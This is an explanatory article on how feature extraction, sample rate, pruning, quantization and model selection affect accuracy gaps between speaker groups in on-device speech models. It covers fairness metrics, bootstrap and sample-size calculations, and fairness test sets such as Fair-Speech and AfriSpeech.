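# How feature extraction, model compression and model selection change accuracy gaps between groups in on-device machine learning

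## On-device speech models and the choices made in building them

On-device machine learning, or edge machine learning, means running a trained model on the user's own phone, watch, earbud or smart speaker instead of on a remote server. Recordings can stay on the device, and the feature works without a network connection. But the model has to fit the device's limited memory, processing power and battery. Much of this software handles speech, and speech models often make more mistakes for some groups, such as speakers with a regional or foreign accent, than for others.

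*Amazon's Alexa and Google Home show accent bias*, a 2018 story in the South China Morning Post, describes how Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, responded to two Vancouver residents, Meghan Cruz and Andrea Moncada. Alexa gave Cruz, who has a West Coast accent, the temperature in Berlin and the square root of 128. Moncada grew up in Colombia and has a light Spanish accent. When she asked for a sum, Alexa apologised, and when she asked it to turn the music off, the volume went up. According to a fuller version at NDTV, the story accompanied a test in which the Washington Post and two research groups tried thousands of commands from more than 100 people. In another study, covered by VentureBeat, non-native speakers regularly felt that they struggled even to wake Google Assistant.

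These two complaints probably concern different models. *Towards Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) describes a typical voice service in which the device detects the wake word, then sends the recording to a cloud service that authenticates the user and works out what the user wants. Trouble with waking the assistant therefore points to the small model on the device, while Moncada's trouble with the music more likely arose on a server. For the on-device model, the question is which engineering choices change the difference between two such users, and by how much.

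### Three speech tasks

Keyword spotting means detecting one of a small set of spoken words, such as "stop" or a wake word. Apple's *Hey Siri* describes a detector in which a neural network takes in about 0.2 seconds of sound at a time and gives a probability for each of about 20 classes of speech sound. A second step, which needs much less computation, adds up the values that occur in the right order for the phrase, and the assistant wakes if the total is high enough. Keyword spotters usually run all the time, so they have the tightest resource limits of the three tasks. A wake word also lasts only about a second, with no surrounding sentence to help identify it when a vowel is unusual. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this makes the task particularly sensitive to differences between speakers.

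Speech recognition turns a whole utterance into text, and neighbouring words help the model recognize one that the microphone caught badly. The vocabulary is open, so the model has to tell apart far more sounds than a wake-word detector does. Siri's main recognizer used thousands of sound classes, while its wake-word detector needed about 20. Speech recognition models are therefore larger, and for years they ran mainly on servers. In a later account from the time of iOS 17, Apple notes that its recent devices can run speech recognition locally.

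Speaker verification means deciding whether a voice belongs to the person who enrolled. To enroll on an iPhone, the owner says five sample phrases. A network turns each phrase into a fixed-length list of numbers, and is trained so that lists from the same person are close together and lists from different people are further apart. When someone later says the wake phrase, the phone computes the same kind of list and measures its distance from the stored ones. The model can fail by rejecting the owner or by accepting someone else.

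### The workflow and its limits

The devices differ enormously in capacity. The smallest are microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside sensors and wearables. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically use less than a milliwatt of power and have 32 to 512 kilobytes of working memory, often with under a megabyte of permanent storage. Many also lack circuitry for arithmetic with decimal fractions. A phone has far more power, memory and storage, but a program that runs all day may use only a small fraction of them.

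*Tiny, Always-on, and Fragile* (Hutiri, Ding and colleagues, 2023) maps the decisions developers make within such limits. Developers who have training data can train a new model, which means choosing a sample rate, input features, an algorithm and its settings, while those without data download a model that somebody else trained. They then check the model against the memory, computing and power budget. If it fits, it can go onto the device; otherwise, they either train a lighter architecture or compress the existing model.

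Choosing the data means deciding whose voices to record and where. Apple's first training examples for "Hey Siri" came from people who happened to say the phrase while pressing the button, before the hands-free feature existed. For testing, the company commissioned recordings by native speakers of each language in kitchens, cars, bedrooms and restaurants. Someone in Moncada's position would not appear in such a test set. Hardware affects this step less than the later ones, but the wake-word system does not record attempts that fail to trigger it, which are the examples a developer would most like to have.

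The sample rate is the number of times per second the device measures the sound wave. Benchmarks for keyword spotting commonly use 16,000 measurements per second (16 kHz), while many devices record at 8 kHz because of their microphones or to save power. The lower rate halves the data and loses the highest frequencies.

Most small speech models take as input a set of features computed from the sound wave, not the raw wave itself. The developer cuts the wave into short overlapping frames, typically 20 to 40 milliseconds long, and measures the energy of each frame in a set of frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces pitches roughly as human hearing does, and the logarithms of the energies form a log-mel spectrogram. A further transformation gives mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a shorter and less redundant summary. The developer chooses the frame length, frame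 step, number of bands and number of coefficients, which together determine the size of the input and therefore the amount of arithmetic per prediction. The wake-word model of López and colleagues uses 29 frames of 13 coefficients for 1.5 seconds of sound, or 377 numbers, compared with 24,000 for the same length of raw sound at 16 kHz.

Choosing an architecture means deciding what kind of network to use and how large to make it. Apple typically used five hidden layers of 32, 128 or 192 units, depending on memory and power. The number of connections between two equal layers grows with the square of their width, so going from 32 to 192 units multiplies them by 36. An early iPhone version used networks of both sizes. The small one ran on a low-power auxiliary processor, and when its score was high enough, it woke the main processor, which checked the sound again with the large one. Before iPhones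 could use an auxiliary processor for this, "Hey Siri" worked only while the phone was charging, according to an Apple article on personalising the feature.

Training usually happens on servers because the device lacks the resources. The developer decides how to weight or balance the examples, whether to distort some of them to make the model more robust, how much to adjust the model's weights at each step (the learning rate) and when to stop. The device still affects training indirectly. Apple generally trained three versions of its detector, one for each limit on processing power, and each took about a day.

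If the model is too large or too slow, developers compress it next. Pruning removes weights or whole layers from a trained network, and the share of weights it sets to zero is called the sparsity. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the usual ways of getting a neural network onto a microcontroller. At 32 bits each, the 145,600 parameters in López and colleagues' model would take up about 582 kilobytes, more than the entire working memory of the microcontrollers described above. They take up 146 kilobytes at 8 bits and 73 at 4 bits. Apple's more recent always-on detector uses 4 bits per weight.

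After these steps, the developer has several candidate models and must choose one using a selection criterion. The default criterion is the highest average accuracy or the lowest average error among the models that fit the budget. López and colleagues, for example, chose among successive versions of their network by error on validation data, without reference to speaker groups. The number of candidates depends on the available computing time, because each one must be trained.

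A wake-word model then needs a threshold, the score above which the device responds. A lower threshold means fewer missed calls but more false alarms, and on a battery-powered device each false alarm also starts up hardware that was asleep. Apple aimed for false-alarm rates as low as one a week, and needed thousands of hours of recordings to measure rates that low. It also added a second, lower threshold. A score between the two does not wake the assistant, but makes the detector more sensitive for a few seconds in case the user tries again. This helps people whom the detector tends to miss, though they still have to repeat themselves.

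On the Apple Watch, the detector ran only after the wearer raised a wrist, used about 5% of the computing budget, and at times missed the start of the phrase. Once a product is in use, false alarms are fairly easy to count, but missed activations are harder because they leave no recording. Apple estimated them from scores just above the threshold and from near misses on devices that its development staff carried. If a detector often missed speakers from a group that was rare among the staff, these estimates might well fail to show it.

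### Gaps from the data and gaps from later choices

Unrepresentative training data is a common and sometimes correct explanation for differences in accuracy between groups. In the Spanish wake-word recordings that López and colleagues used for training and validation, 58% of the samples came from men, and the most common accent was that of central southern Spain. A model trained on these recordings may work better for the larger groups regardless of later development choices. But Hutiri and Ding stress that bias can arise at every stage of development, and López and colleagues note that gaps can persist even with balanced data because of design choices or feature selection.

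To measure how much a later choice adds to the gap between groups, a developer keeps the training and test data fixed, changes only that choice and compares the gap before and after. Suppose a model gets 10% of words wrong for one group and 14% for another, and after pruning the figures are 12% and 20%. The gap has grown from 4 to 8 percentage points, so pruning added 4 points, and the other 4 came from the data or an earlier decision. A developer who tracked only the average error rate would see it rise, but not that it rose by 6 points for the second group and 2 for the first.

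This bookkeeping is limited because the effect of a later choice can depend on a weakness that the data created. For instance, pruning may remove what little the network had learned from a small group. The 4 added points then reflect the combination of pruning and that dataset, and the same pruning might add none on other data. Testing each choice on several datasets reduces the risk of reading too much into one result.

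### The keyword-spotting study

The study by Hutiri and colleagues is the broadest application of this method to on-device speech. They varied the choices in the table below on five datasets in four languages, with 35 keywords in each.

| Choice | Settings |
|---|---|
| Mel frequency bands | 20, 26, 32, 40, 60, 80 |
| MFCCs | none (log-mel spectrogram used directly), 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Frame length | 20, 25, 30, 40 milliseconds |
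| Frame step | 40%, 50%, 60% of frame length |
| Window function (how each frame fades at its edges) | Hamming, Hann |
| Sample rate | 8, 16 kHz |
| Architecture | standard, low-latency |
| Sparsity after pruning | 20%, 50%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% |
| Pruning frequency | every 10 or 100 training steps |
| Pruning schedule | constant sparsity, or a fast rise that levels off |
| Learning rate during pruning | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 |

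The options in the first five rows combine to give 864 feature settings. Hutiri and colleagues trained one model for each setting with each of the two architectures at each of the two sample rates, or 3,456 models per dataset and 17,280 in all. Both architectures are small convolutional networks, which slide learned filters across the spectrogram. The standard architecture has two convolutional layers and one dense layer, in which every unit connects to every input. The low-latency architecture has one convolutional layer and two dense layers, and needs fewer operations.

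For each dataset, architecture and sample rate, the researchers then chose up to nine of the best models, some for their accuracy, some for their small gap between groups and some for both. They pruned each of the resulting 169 models in 72 ways, which produced 12,168 pruned models. For every model they recorded accuracy and reliability bias, which measures how far each group's performance is from overall performance. Because they trained each combination of settings only once, patterns across hundreds of models are much more reliable than a difference between two individual models, which may be partly luck.

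One dataset was Google Speech Commands, a public collection of 104,541 English recordings. It had no gender labels, so the researchers paid crowd workers to mark each voice as male or female. About 30% of the training recordings were female, so the researchers filled each training batch with equal numbers of male and female recordings. The test recordings remained 29% female. The other four datasets, in English, German, French and Kinyarwanda, came from the Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus, whose speakers state their own gender. For these, the researchers kept equal numbers of male and female recordings for every keyword. The resulting datasets ranged from 53,608 recordings for Kinyarwanda to 200,628 for English.

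Each of these four datasets is exactly balanced as a whole, but not within its splits. The Kinyarwanda validation data, for example, contain 3,580 female and 1,801 male recordings. The researchers also split the data by speaker-keyword pair, so the same person may appear in both the training and test data saying different words. The Kinyarwanda dataset has far fewer speakers than the others, so its results warrant the most caution.

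The study compares only two genders, so it does not measure accuracy gaps by accent or age, or for people outside those two categories. Crowd workers may have mislabelled the gender of men with high voices and women with low ones. All the models are small convolutional networks, and other kinds may behave differently. Hutiri and colleagues tested pruning but not quantization, even though many microcontrollers cannot run a typical model without it.

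## Measuring a gap between groups

Before changing anything, a developer needs a baseline error rate for each group. This involves deciding how to define the groups, which errors to count and how to summarize several error rates in one or two numbers.

### Defining the groups

The simplest way to learn a speaker's gender, age or accent is to ask. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* for Fair-Speech, a Meta test set of voice commands from 593 paid speakers in the United States. If nobody asked, the developer can pay listeners to guess, as Hutiri and colleagues did for Google Speech Commands.

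When listeners label speakers' gender by ear, their mistakes can make the measured gap smaller or larger than the real one. Suppose a model gets 10% of men's words wrong and 14% of women's, the groups are equally large, and listeners mislabel one speaker in ten at random. The measured error rates are then 10.4% and 13.6%, which shrinks the gap from 4 points to 3.2. But listeners' mistakes are probably not random. If the model makes more errors on high voices, and listeners mistake high-voiced men for women, the men's group loses the speakers with the most errors and the gap looks larger than it is.

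Groups also overlap, and a gap on one attribute may come from another. On Fair-Speech, a large version of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognition model, gets 7.9% of words wrong for men and 3.9% for women. But men made many more of the recordings than women among Black speakers, whose error rate is 9.5%, while women made more among Asian speakers, whose error rate is 3.7%. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) tested three other models on the same recordings and compared only groups that matched on every other recorded attribute. The overall gender gap disappeared, although women did much worse than men in some subgroups and much better in others. An age gap also disappeared. People aged 31 to 45 had shown more errors than both younger and older adults, which was suspicious because voices change little in middle age.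 The higher error rate for Black speakers remained.

The unmatched gap is still worth reporting because it describes the results that men and women in the test set actually got. The matched gap is more useful for finding the cause. Matching is easier if the test set's designers plan for it, as with *FairLENS* (2024), a law-enforcement speech dataset meant to be balanced within intersecting subgroups as well as within each attribute.

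Many developers have no data on speakers' attributes, such as age or accent. The most reliable remedy is to recruit a test panel and ask its members for theirs, since only the test data need labels. Developers can also look for groups with high error rates directly. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues) describes work at Amazon that first identifies groups of speakers who get worse results and then tries to improve those results. A developer could, for example, cluster speakers by the lists of numbers that a speaker-verification model computes from their voices, and compare error rates across clusters. One cluster will always have the worst results, if only by chance, so the developer should confirm the finding on new speakers. Each cluster may also mix accents or ages, in which case similar error rates across clusters would not rule out a gap between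 accent or age groups.

### Choosing an error measure

For speech recognition, the usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

Because inserted words count, a model that produces long stretches of invented text can exceed 100%.

Calculating a group's error rate from all its words pooled together gives more weight to speakers who recorded more words. If one speaker recorded 900 words with a 20% error rate and another recorded 100 words with a 5% error rate, the pooled rate is 18.5%, while the average of the two speakers' rates is 12.5%. Herron and colleagues recommend computing a rate for each speaker first and then averaging, so that each speaker counts equally.

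In keyword spotting, plain accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. If 95 of 100 recordings contain no wake word, a model that never responds is 95% accurate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem by using all four outcomes: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

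On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0. A model that never responds also scores 0, by convention. A more general formula covers many keywords at once. Hutiri and colleagues compared MCC with four other scores, saw the same trends in all of them and reported only MCC. MCC depends partly on how often each keyword occurs, so a comparison between groups is fair only if the groups say each keyword at about the same rate.

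Wake-word detection and speaker verification need two error rates per group, one for false rejects (the device ignores or refuses its owner) and one for false accepts (it responds to the wrong sound or person). Suppose a verification model rejects 9% of genuine attempts and accepts 1% of impostors in one group, but rejects 1% and accepts 9% in another. With equal numbers of genuine and impostor attempts, both groups have a combined error rate of 5%, so the gap is zero. Yet people in the first group are refused by their own phones more often, and phones in the second are much easier for someone else to open. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that voices change with age and health, and that the resulting false rejections can lock people out of their bank accounts.

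Equalised odds, the standard criterion for such cases, requires groups to have equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates. It is harder to apply to wake words because many false alarms come from a television or radio and so belong to no user group. A developer can report those false alarms per hour for the whole device and missed activations separately for each group.

### Four measures of a gap

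Let E be a group's error rate, and let P be its performance on a score where higher is better, such as MCC. The common measures are:

- group gap = E(worst-served group) − E(best-served group), in percentage points
- group ratio = E(worst-served group) / E(best-served group)
- worst-group error = E(worst-served group)
- reliability bias = the sum over all groups of |ln(P(group) / P(overall))|

Hutiri and colleagues designed reliability bias to count favouring a group as much as disadvantaging one. It takes the logarithm of each group's performance divided by overall performance, then adds up the absolute values. With the logarithm, performing half as well as overall and twice as well give values of equal size and opposite sign. If overall MCC is 0.80 and two groups score 0.82 and 0.78, the logarithms are ln(0.82/0.80) = 0.0247 and ln(0.78/0.80) = −0.0253. Their absolute values add up to about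 0.05, and equal performance would give 0.

For two groups on either side of the overall score, reliability bias is the logarithm of their performance ratio, here ln(0.82/0.78). Each additional group adds a term, so a figure for two genders is not comparable with one for seven accents. If P is accuracy and both groups do well, the measure can be small even when their error rates differ greatly. Accuracies of 98% and 96% give a reliability bias of only about 0.02, although the second group has twice the error rate.

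These measures can disagree about whether a change helped. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, report error rates for whisper-base, one of the smallest Whisper models, before and after 4-bit quantization:

| | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| WER, Canadian accent | 9.6% | 12.3% |
| WER, African accent (worst-group error) | 24.9% | 27.8% |
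| Group gap | 15.3 points | 15.5 points |
| Group ratio | 2.59 | 2.26 |

Quantization raised the error rate by 2.7 points for Canadian-accented speakers and 2.9 points for African-accented speakers. The ratio between the two rates still fell, because the Canadian rate started much lower and so rose by 28%, compared with 12% for the African rate. A developer who tracked only the ratio would conclude that quantization made the model fairer, although it made the model less accurate for both groups and slightly widened the absolute gap.

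The gap grows when the worst-served group's error rate rises by more points than the best-served group's. The ratio falls when the worst-served group's increase is less than the starting ratio times the best-served group's increase. Here that limit is 2.59 × 2.7, or 7.0 points, so any increase between 2.7 and 7.0 points for African-accented speakers would have widened the gap and lowered the ratio. This is common when compression raises every group's error rate. For example, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026) reports that heavy pruning widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 points, while the ratio fell from 1.99 to 1.92.

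A sensible minimum is to report each group's error rate, the worst-group error and the gap, both before and after the change. Kolluri and colleagues chose worst-group error as their main measure before they analysed the results, and also reported the gap and ratio. Worst-group error is the hardest of these to improve by accident, because making the model less accurate for the other groups does not lower it.

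The ratio adds the most information beyond the difference when error rates are low. Rates of 1% and 3% are only 2 points apart, but the model fails three times as often for one group as for the other. The ratio is also least stable at low error rates. With 100 recordings per group, one extra mistake for the best-served group raises its rate from 1% to 2% and halves the ratio. The best- or worst-served group can also change from one model to the next, so it helps to also track the gap between a fixed pair of groups.

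### How certain is a group's error rate?

The standard error describes how far a measured rate typically falls from the rate on an unlimited number of similar recordings. If a model gets each of n independent recordings right or wrong, and p is the share it gets wrong, then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 recordings and 4.1 with 53. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

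The whisper-base comparison uses 116 Canadian and 53 African clips. If each clip contained ten words and every word were independent, the standard errors before quantization would be about 0.9 points for the Canadian clips and 1.9 points for the African clips. The 0.2-point rise in the gap is therefore too small to be evidence of a real increase, and some of the fall in the ratio may also be noise.

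Errors on different words and recordings are not independent, because a model that misrecognizes a speaker once tends to do so again. If each speaker makes m recordings and the errors on any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the group's error rate is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 30 recordings per speaker and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 6.8 times as large, so the confidence interval should be √6.8, or 2.6, times as wide as the simple formula implies.

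*Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) compares two ways of running a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data many times. In a simulation, resampling single utterances gave 95% intervals that contained the true difference between two models only 54% of the time. Resampling whole blocks of related utterances, such as all those from one speaker, raised this to 95%. On real recordings of meetings, the block intervals were about twice as wide as the single-utterance intervals.

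To apply this to a gap, the developer draws speakers at random from each group, with replacement, until the sample has as many speakers as the original group. Each time a speaker is drawn, all of their recordings are added to the sample. The developer computes the gap, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. When the developer does not know which recordings belong to the same block, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes how to estimate the blocks from the data.

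Ignoring which speaker produced each utterance can make a test show a gap between groups that does not exist. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated two groups of 100 speakers with identical true error rates and large differences between individual speakers. A bootstrap that resampled utterances gave a falsely significant gap in 42.6% of trials, when the rate should have been 5%.

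They then compared men and women on the two standard test sets of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Men had 14% fewer errors than women on one set and 34% more on the other. Both differences were significant under the utterance bootstrap. But the sets have only 40 and 33 speakers, and neither difference was significant in a regression that gave each speaker its own effect. The regression models the logarithm of the expected number of errors as the sum of the logarithm of the number of words, a group effect, a speaker effect and any other factors the developer wants to hold constant. It is a good alternative to the bootstrap when groups differ in several ways at once.

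### Comparing two models

A developer who compares a model before and after compression should run both versions on the same recordings and analyze the differences between their results. A mumbled recording is hard for both versions, so much of its difficulty cancels out. A paired permutation test is suitable for this. The developer randomly decides for each speaker whether to swap the two versions' results, recomputes the average difference across all speakers, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

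Statistical tests should be applied to the change in the gap, which is one group's change in error minus the other's. A significant increase in error for one group but not the other does not show that the gap grew, because the two increases may be nearly the same size. Ginjala et al. and Kolluri et al. both used paired tests but treated utterances, rather than speakers, as the independent units, so their results are probably somewhat less certain than their p-values indicate.

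Testing many groups also produces false positives. With 62 accents and a 5% threshold, about three will appear significant even if nothing changed. Ginjala and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank k with 5% × k / (number of tests). The last p-value at or below its threshold, and every p-value ranked before it, count as significant. On average, at most 5% of these results are false positives.

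A similar effect applies to the group gap, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of several noisy numbers. If seven groups have the same true error rate and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the measured gap will still average about 5.4 points. This noise also matters when a developer picks the model with the smallest measured gap.

### How many recordings does a 2-point gap require?

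Suppose that a keyword spotter's true error rates are 10% for one group and 12% for another, and that every recording comes from a different person. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The number of recordings needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

In the normal distribution, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. If each person makes ten recordings with a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises by a factor of 1.9 to about 7,300 recordings from 730 people. Detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many recordings.

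For speech recognition, where each speaker has a word error rate, Herron and colleagues give a formula based on the number of speakers:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread between speakers)² / (gap)²

They take 15 points as a reasonable standard deviation between speakers and find that detecting a 10-point gap requires about 35 speakers per group. With the same standard deviation, detecting a 2-point gap requires about 880 speakers per group, more than Fair-Speech has in total. Recording more sentences from each speaker makes the estimate of that speaker's rate more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between speakers.

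Detecting a change in the gap is easier. For example, both groups might start with a 10% error rate, and compression might raise one group's rate to 12% while switching the model's answer between right and wrong on 6% of recordings in each group. A paired comparison, which tests the original and compressed models on the same recordings, would then need about 2,300 independent recordings per group. Testing the two models on separate recordings would take about 7,400 per group for each model.

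### Test sets with speaker attributes

Three public collections supply much of the evidence on compression and group gaps in speech recognition.

| Test set | Size | Speaker attributes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Speech | 593 speakers, about 26,500 commands | Age, gender, ethnicity, income, first language | Some ethnic groups have only 17 or 22 speakers |
| Common Voice 25, English test data | 16,398 read sentences | Accent, gender, age (all optional) | Most clips have no usable accent label |
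| AfriSpeech-200, test data | 750 speakers, about 6,300 read clips | Accent, country, gender, age group | About 7 speakers per accent |

Of the three, Fair-Speech is the closest to the speech a voice assistant receives. Participants recorded themselves on mobile devices, responding in their own words to prompts such as how they would search for a song. The published data cover ages 18 to 65, so they can't be used to find problems for children or people over 65. Veliche and colleagues checked 200 of the transcripts and found an error rate of 1.5%. That is small compared with most gaps in the data, but it could matter for a gap of 1 or 2 points if the mistakes were concentrated in one dialect.

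Common Voice is Mozilla's collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. In the English test data that Ginjala and colleagues used, the seven accents with at least 50 clips account for 2,629 clips, 16% of the total. Volunteers who state their accent may differ from those who leave the field blank. Kolluri and colleagues analysed only groups with at least 200 utterances and 30 minutes of audio, to avoid drawing conclusions from very small samples. The African and Canadian groups in the whisper-base example would be too small under that rule.

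*AfriSpeech-200* (Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues, 2023) describes English recordings by speakers with 120 African accents. About 60% of the recordings are on medical topics. No speaker appears in both the training and test data, so developers can test a model on voices it wasn't trained on. The test data contain 108 accents, with about seven speakers per accent and eight or nine clips per speaker. Seven speakers are far fewer than the 35 needed to detect even a 10-point gap, so it is often better to compare broader groups, such as countries or language families. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) adds conversations, parliamentary speeches and voice commands to these recordings.

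None of the three is a wake-word test set. A developer of a wake-word model can use them to look for groups for which the model is likely to be less accurate, but will still need recordings of the actual phrase.

### When recording quality differs between groups

If one group used cheaper microphones or recorded in noisier rooms, some of its errors come from the recordings and not from how its members speak. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) linked commercial speech recognizers' poor results on a widely used collection of African American English speech to differences in recording quality as well as to dialect.

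The usual check uses the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with that of the background noise. Herron and colleagues discarded all Fair-Speech recordings below 10 decibels, the level at which speech has ten times the power of the noise. This filter is simple, but noise can still differ between groups in the remaining recordings.

Ginjala and colleagues kept the noisy recordings and adjusted for the noise instead. They estimated the signal-to-noise ratio of every Fair-Speech recording, fitted a straight line that predicts WER from that ratio, and tested whether the remaining errors still differed by ethnicity. The errors differed in all 34 combinations of model and numerical precision. The adjustment also raised the error ratio between the worst- and best-served groups every time, by 15% on average, so background noise does not explain the gap in these data.

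The signal-to-noise ratio does not measure echo or distortion, so this control does not account for them. A straight line may also fit poorly if errors rise steeply only in very noisy recordings. The control accounts for noise in the gap at each precision, but not in the change between precisions. Compression might make a model more sensitive to noise, and a group with noisier recordings would then lose more accuracy for that reason alone. To test this, a developer can compare the groups' changes in error within narrow bands of recording quality, or add a regression term that lets the effect of noise differ between the two models.

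An adjusted gap should not replace the raw one. Herron and colleagues point out that low-income speakers may be more likely to record in noisy conditions, both in Fair-Speech and in daily life. If a phone assistant fails partly because of noise in a crowded flat, the person who lives there still gets worse service.

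## Choosing the sample rate, codec and acoustic features

Once a developer has a baseline error rate for each group, they can test different sample rates, codecs (methods of compressing a recording for storage or transmission) and acoustic features. All three choices remove detail from the sound that no later step can restore. If that detail matters more for recognizing some speakers than others, an accuracy gap can arise before training begins.

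### What an 8 kHz sample rate removes

A recording can represent only frequencies below half its sample rate, because each cycle of a sound wave needs more than two measurements. The limit is 8 kHz for a 16 kHz recording and 4 kHz for an 8 kHz recording. The device has to filter out higher frequencies before it samples, or they reappear as lower ones. A 5 kHz tone sampled at 8 kHz produces the same samples as a 3 kHz tone. If a developer makes 8 kHz test data by deleting every second sample of a 16 kHz recording without filtering it first, the hiss of some consonants will shift into the frequency range of vowels.

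In adult speech, the sounds above 4 kHz are mainly fricatives, the hissing consonants in words such as "yes", "stop" and "five". For *Acoustic characteristics of English fricatives*, Jongman, Wayland and Wong (2000) recorded ten women and ten men saying 144 syllables each and measured the frequency at which each fricative was strongest. The average peak was 3,820 Hz for "sh" and its voiced counterpart, 6,839 Hz for "s" and "z", 7,470 Hz for the two "th" sounds, and 7,733 Hz for "f" and "v". An 8 kHz sample rate therefore keeps the typical peak of "sh" and removes the others.

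Across all these fricatives, the peak averaged 6,800 Hz for women and 6,122 Hz for men. Both averages are far above 4 kHz, the upper limit at an 8 kHz sample rate, so the difference doesn't prove that women lose more at that rate. The loss depends on how much useful sound remains below the limit. Stelmachowicz, Pittman and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of stimulus bandwidth on the perception of /s/*, tested this on 80 children and adults, half of them with hearing loss. The listeners heard syllables spoken by a man, a woman and a child, with all sound above 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 9 kHz removed. Recognition of the man's "s" peaked once the limit reached about 4 to 5 kHz, but recognition of the woman's and the child's peaked only at 9 kHz.

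The experiment used one speaker of each kind and human listeners, so it indicates who is likely to lose more but not how many errors a model will make. It also raises doubt about the standard 16 kHz sample rate, which captures frequencies only up to 8 kHz, a limit that lies between the two highest settings tested.

*Gendered speech development in early childhood* cites research on palate size in German and English speakers as evidence that women's higher "s" is partly learned. Individuals also vary widely. *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice* describes an early study of only three speakers in which the peaks for "s" and "z" ranged from 3 to 8 kHz. Some men will therefore lose as much as the average woman. To find the affected users, a developer can measure the peak of each test speaker's "s" in the original recordings, then compare error rates between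 speakers with high and low peaks as well as between genders.

The best evidence of a larger loss for one group concerns children. *Why is automatic recognition of children's speech difficult?* (Li and Russell, 2001) notes that the third resonance of a child's vocal tract often averages above 4 kHz, so an 8 kHz sample rate can remove part of the vowels too. Recognition accuracy for children fell rapidly when the frequency limit was cut below 6 kHz. In *The effects of bandwidth reduction on human and computer recognition*, Russell, D'Arcy and Li found that lowering the limit from 8 to 4 kHz, which is what halving a 16 kHz sample rate does, increased recognition errors more than twice as much for children as for adults. These studies used older recognizers, and a modern network trained on children's 8 kHz speech might lose less. But a family smart speaker that samples at 8 kHz should still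 be tested with children.

### Keyword spotting at 8 and 16 kHz

Hutiri and colleagues found that median accuracy was lower at 8 kHz than at 16 kHz on all five of their keyword-spotting datasets. On Google Speech Commands, the best Matthews correlation coefficient fell from 0.877 to 0.868 for the standard architecture and from 0.804 to 0.778 for the low-latency one.

Median reliability bias was higher at 8 kHz on every dataset except Kinyarwanda. On Google Speech Commands and the German and French datasets, reliability bias also varied more across feature settings at 8 kHz. A developer who picks a setting at 8 kHz without testing it on each group is therefore more likely to end up with a large gap.

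Individual models do not always follow the trend. Among the most accurate Google Speech Commands models, the lower sample rate slightly reduced reliability bias for the standard architecture, from 0.012 to 0.010. For the low-latency architecture, it increased the bias from 0.0007 to 0.041, so the two genders' scores went from almost equal to about 4% apart.

Kinyarwanda was the exception, with lower reliability bias at 8 kHz. This may be because the dataset had few Kinyarwanda speakers, which is at least as plausible as the explanation that a lower sample rate reduces accuracy more for women. That effect would narrow the gap on Kinyarwanda, where the models favoured women, and widen it on German, French and the larger English dataset, where they favoured men. But many low-latency models trained on Google Speech Commands also favoured women, and reliability bias on that dataset was generally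 higher at 8 kHz.

The average effect of sample rate on the gender gap is small. Hutiri and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which splits the variation among models by possible cause. Based on their figures, the dataset accounts for about 59% of the variation in reliability bias. Sample rate, including how its effect differs between datasets, accounts for about 1% of the total, or 3% of the variation within datasets. About a third of the total is unexplained, and some of that is probably due to chance in training.

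### What codecs remove

A codec can affect a model if the device compresses speech before the model receives it, as when an earbud sends sound to a phone, or if the training recordings were compressed, perhaps years earlier.

Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), in *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio*, tested three kinds of codec: the traditional telephone codecs G.711 and G.729A; Opus, which many internet calling services use; and the neural codecs EnCodec and Descript, which are networks trained to compress and reconstruct sound. To compare genders, they ran every codec on all the recordings in TIMIT, in which 630 American speakers read ten sentences each. They scored the compressed recordings with ViSQOL, a program that predicts how good each one would sound to a listener by comparing it with the original.

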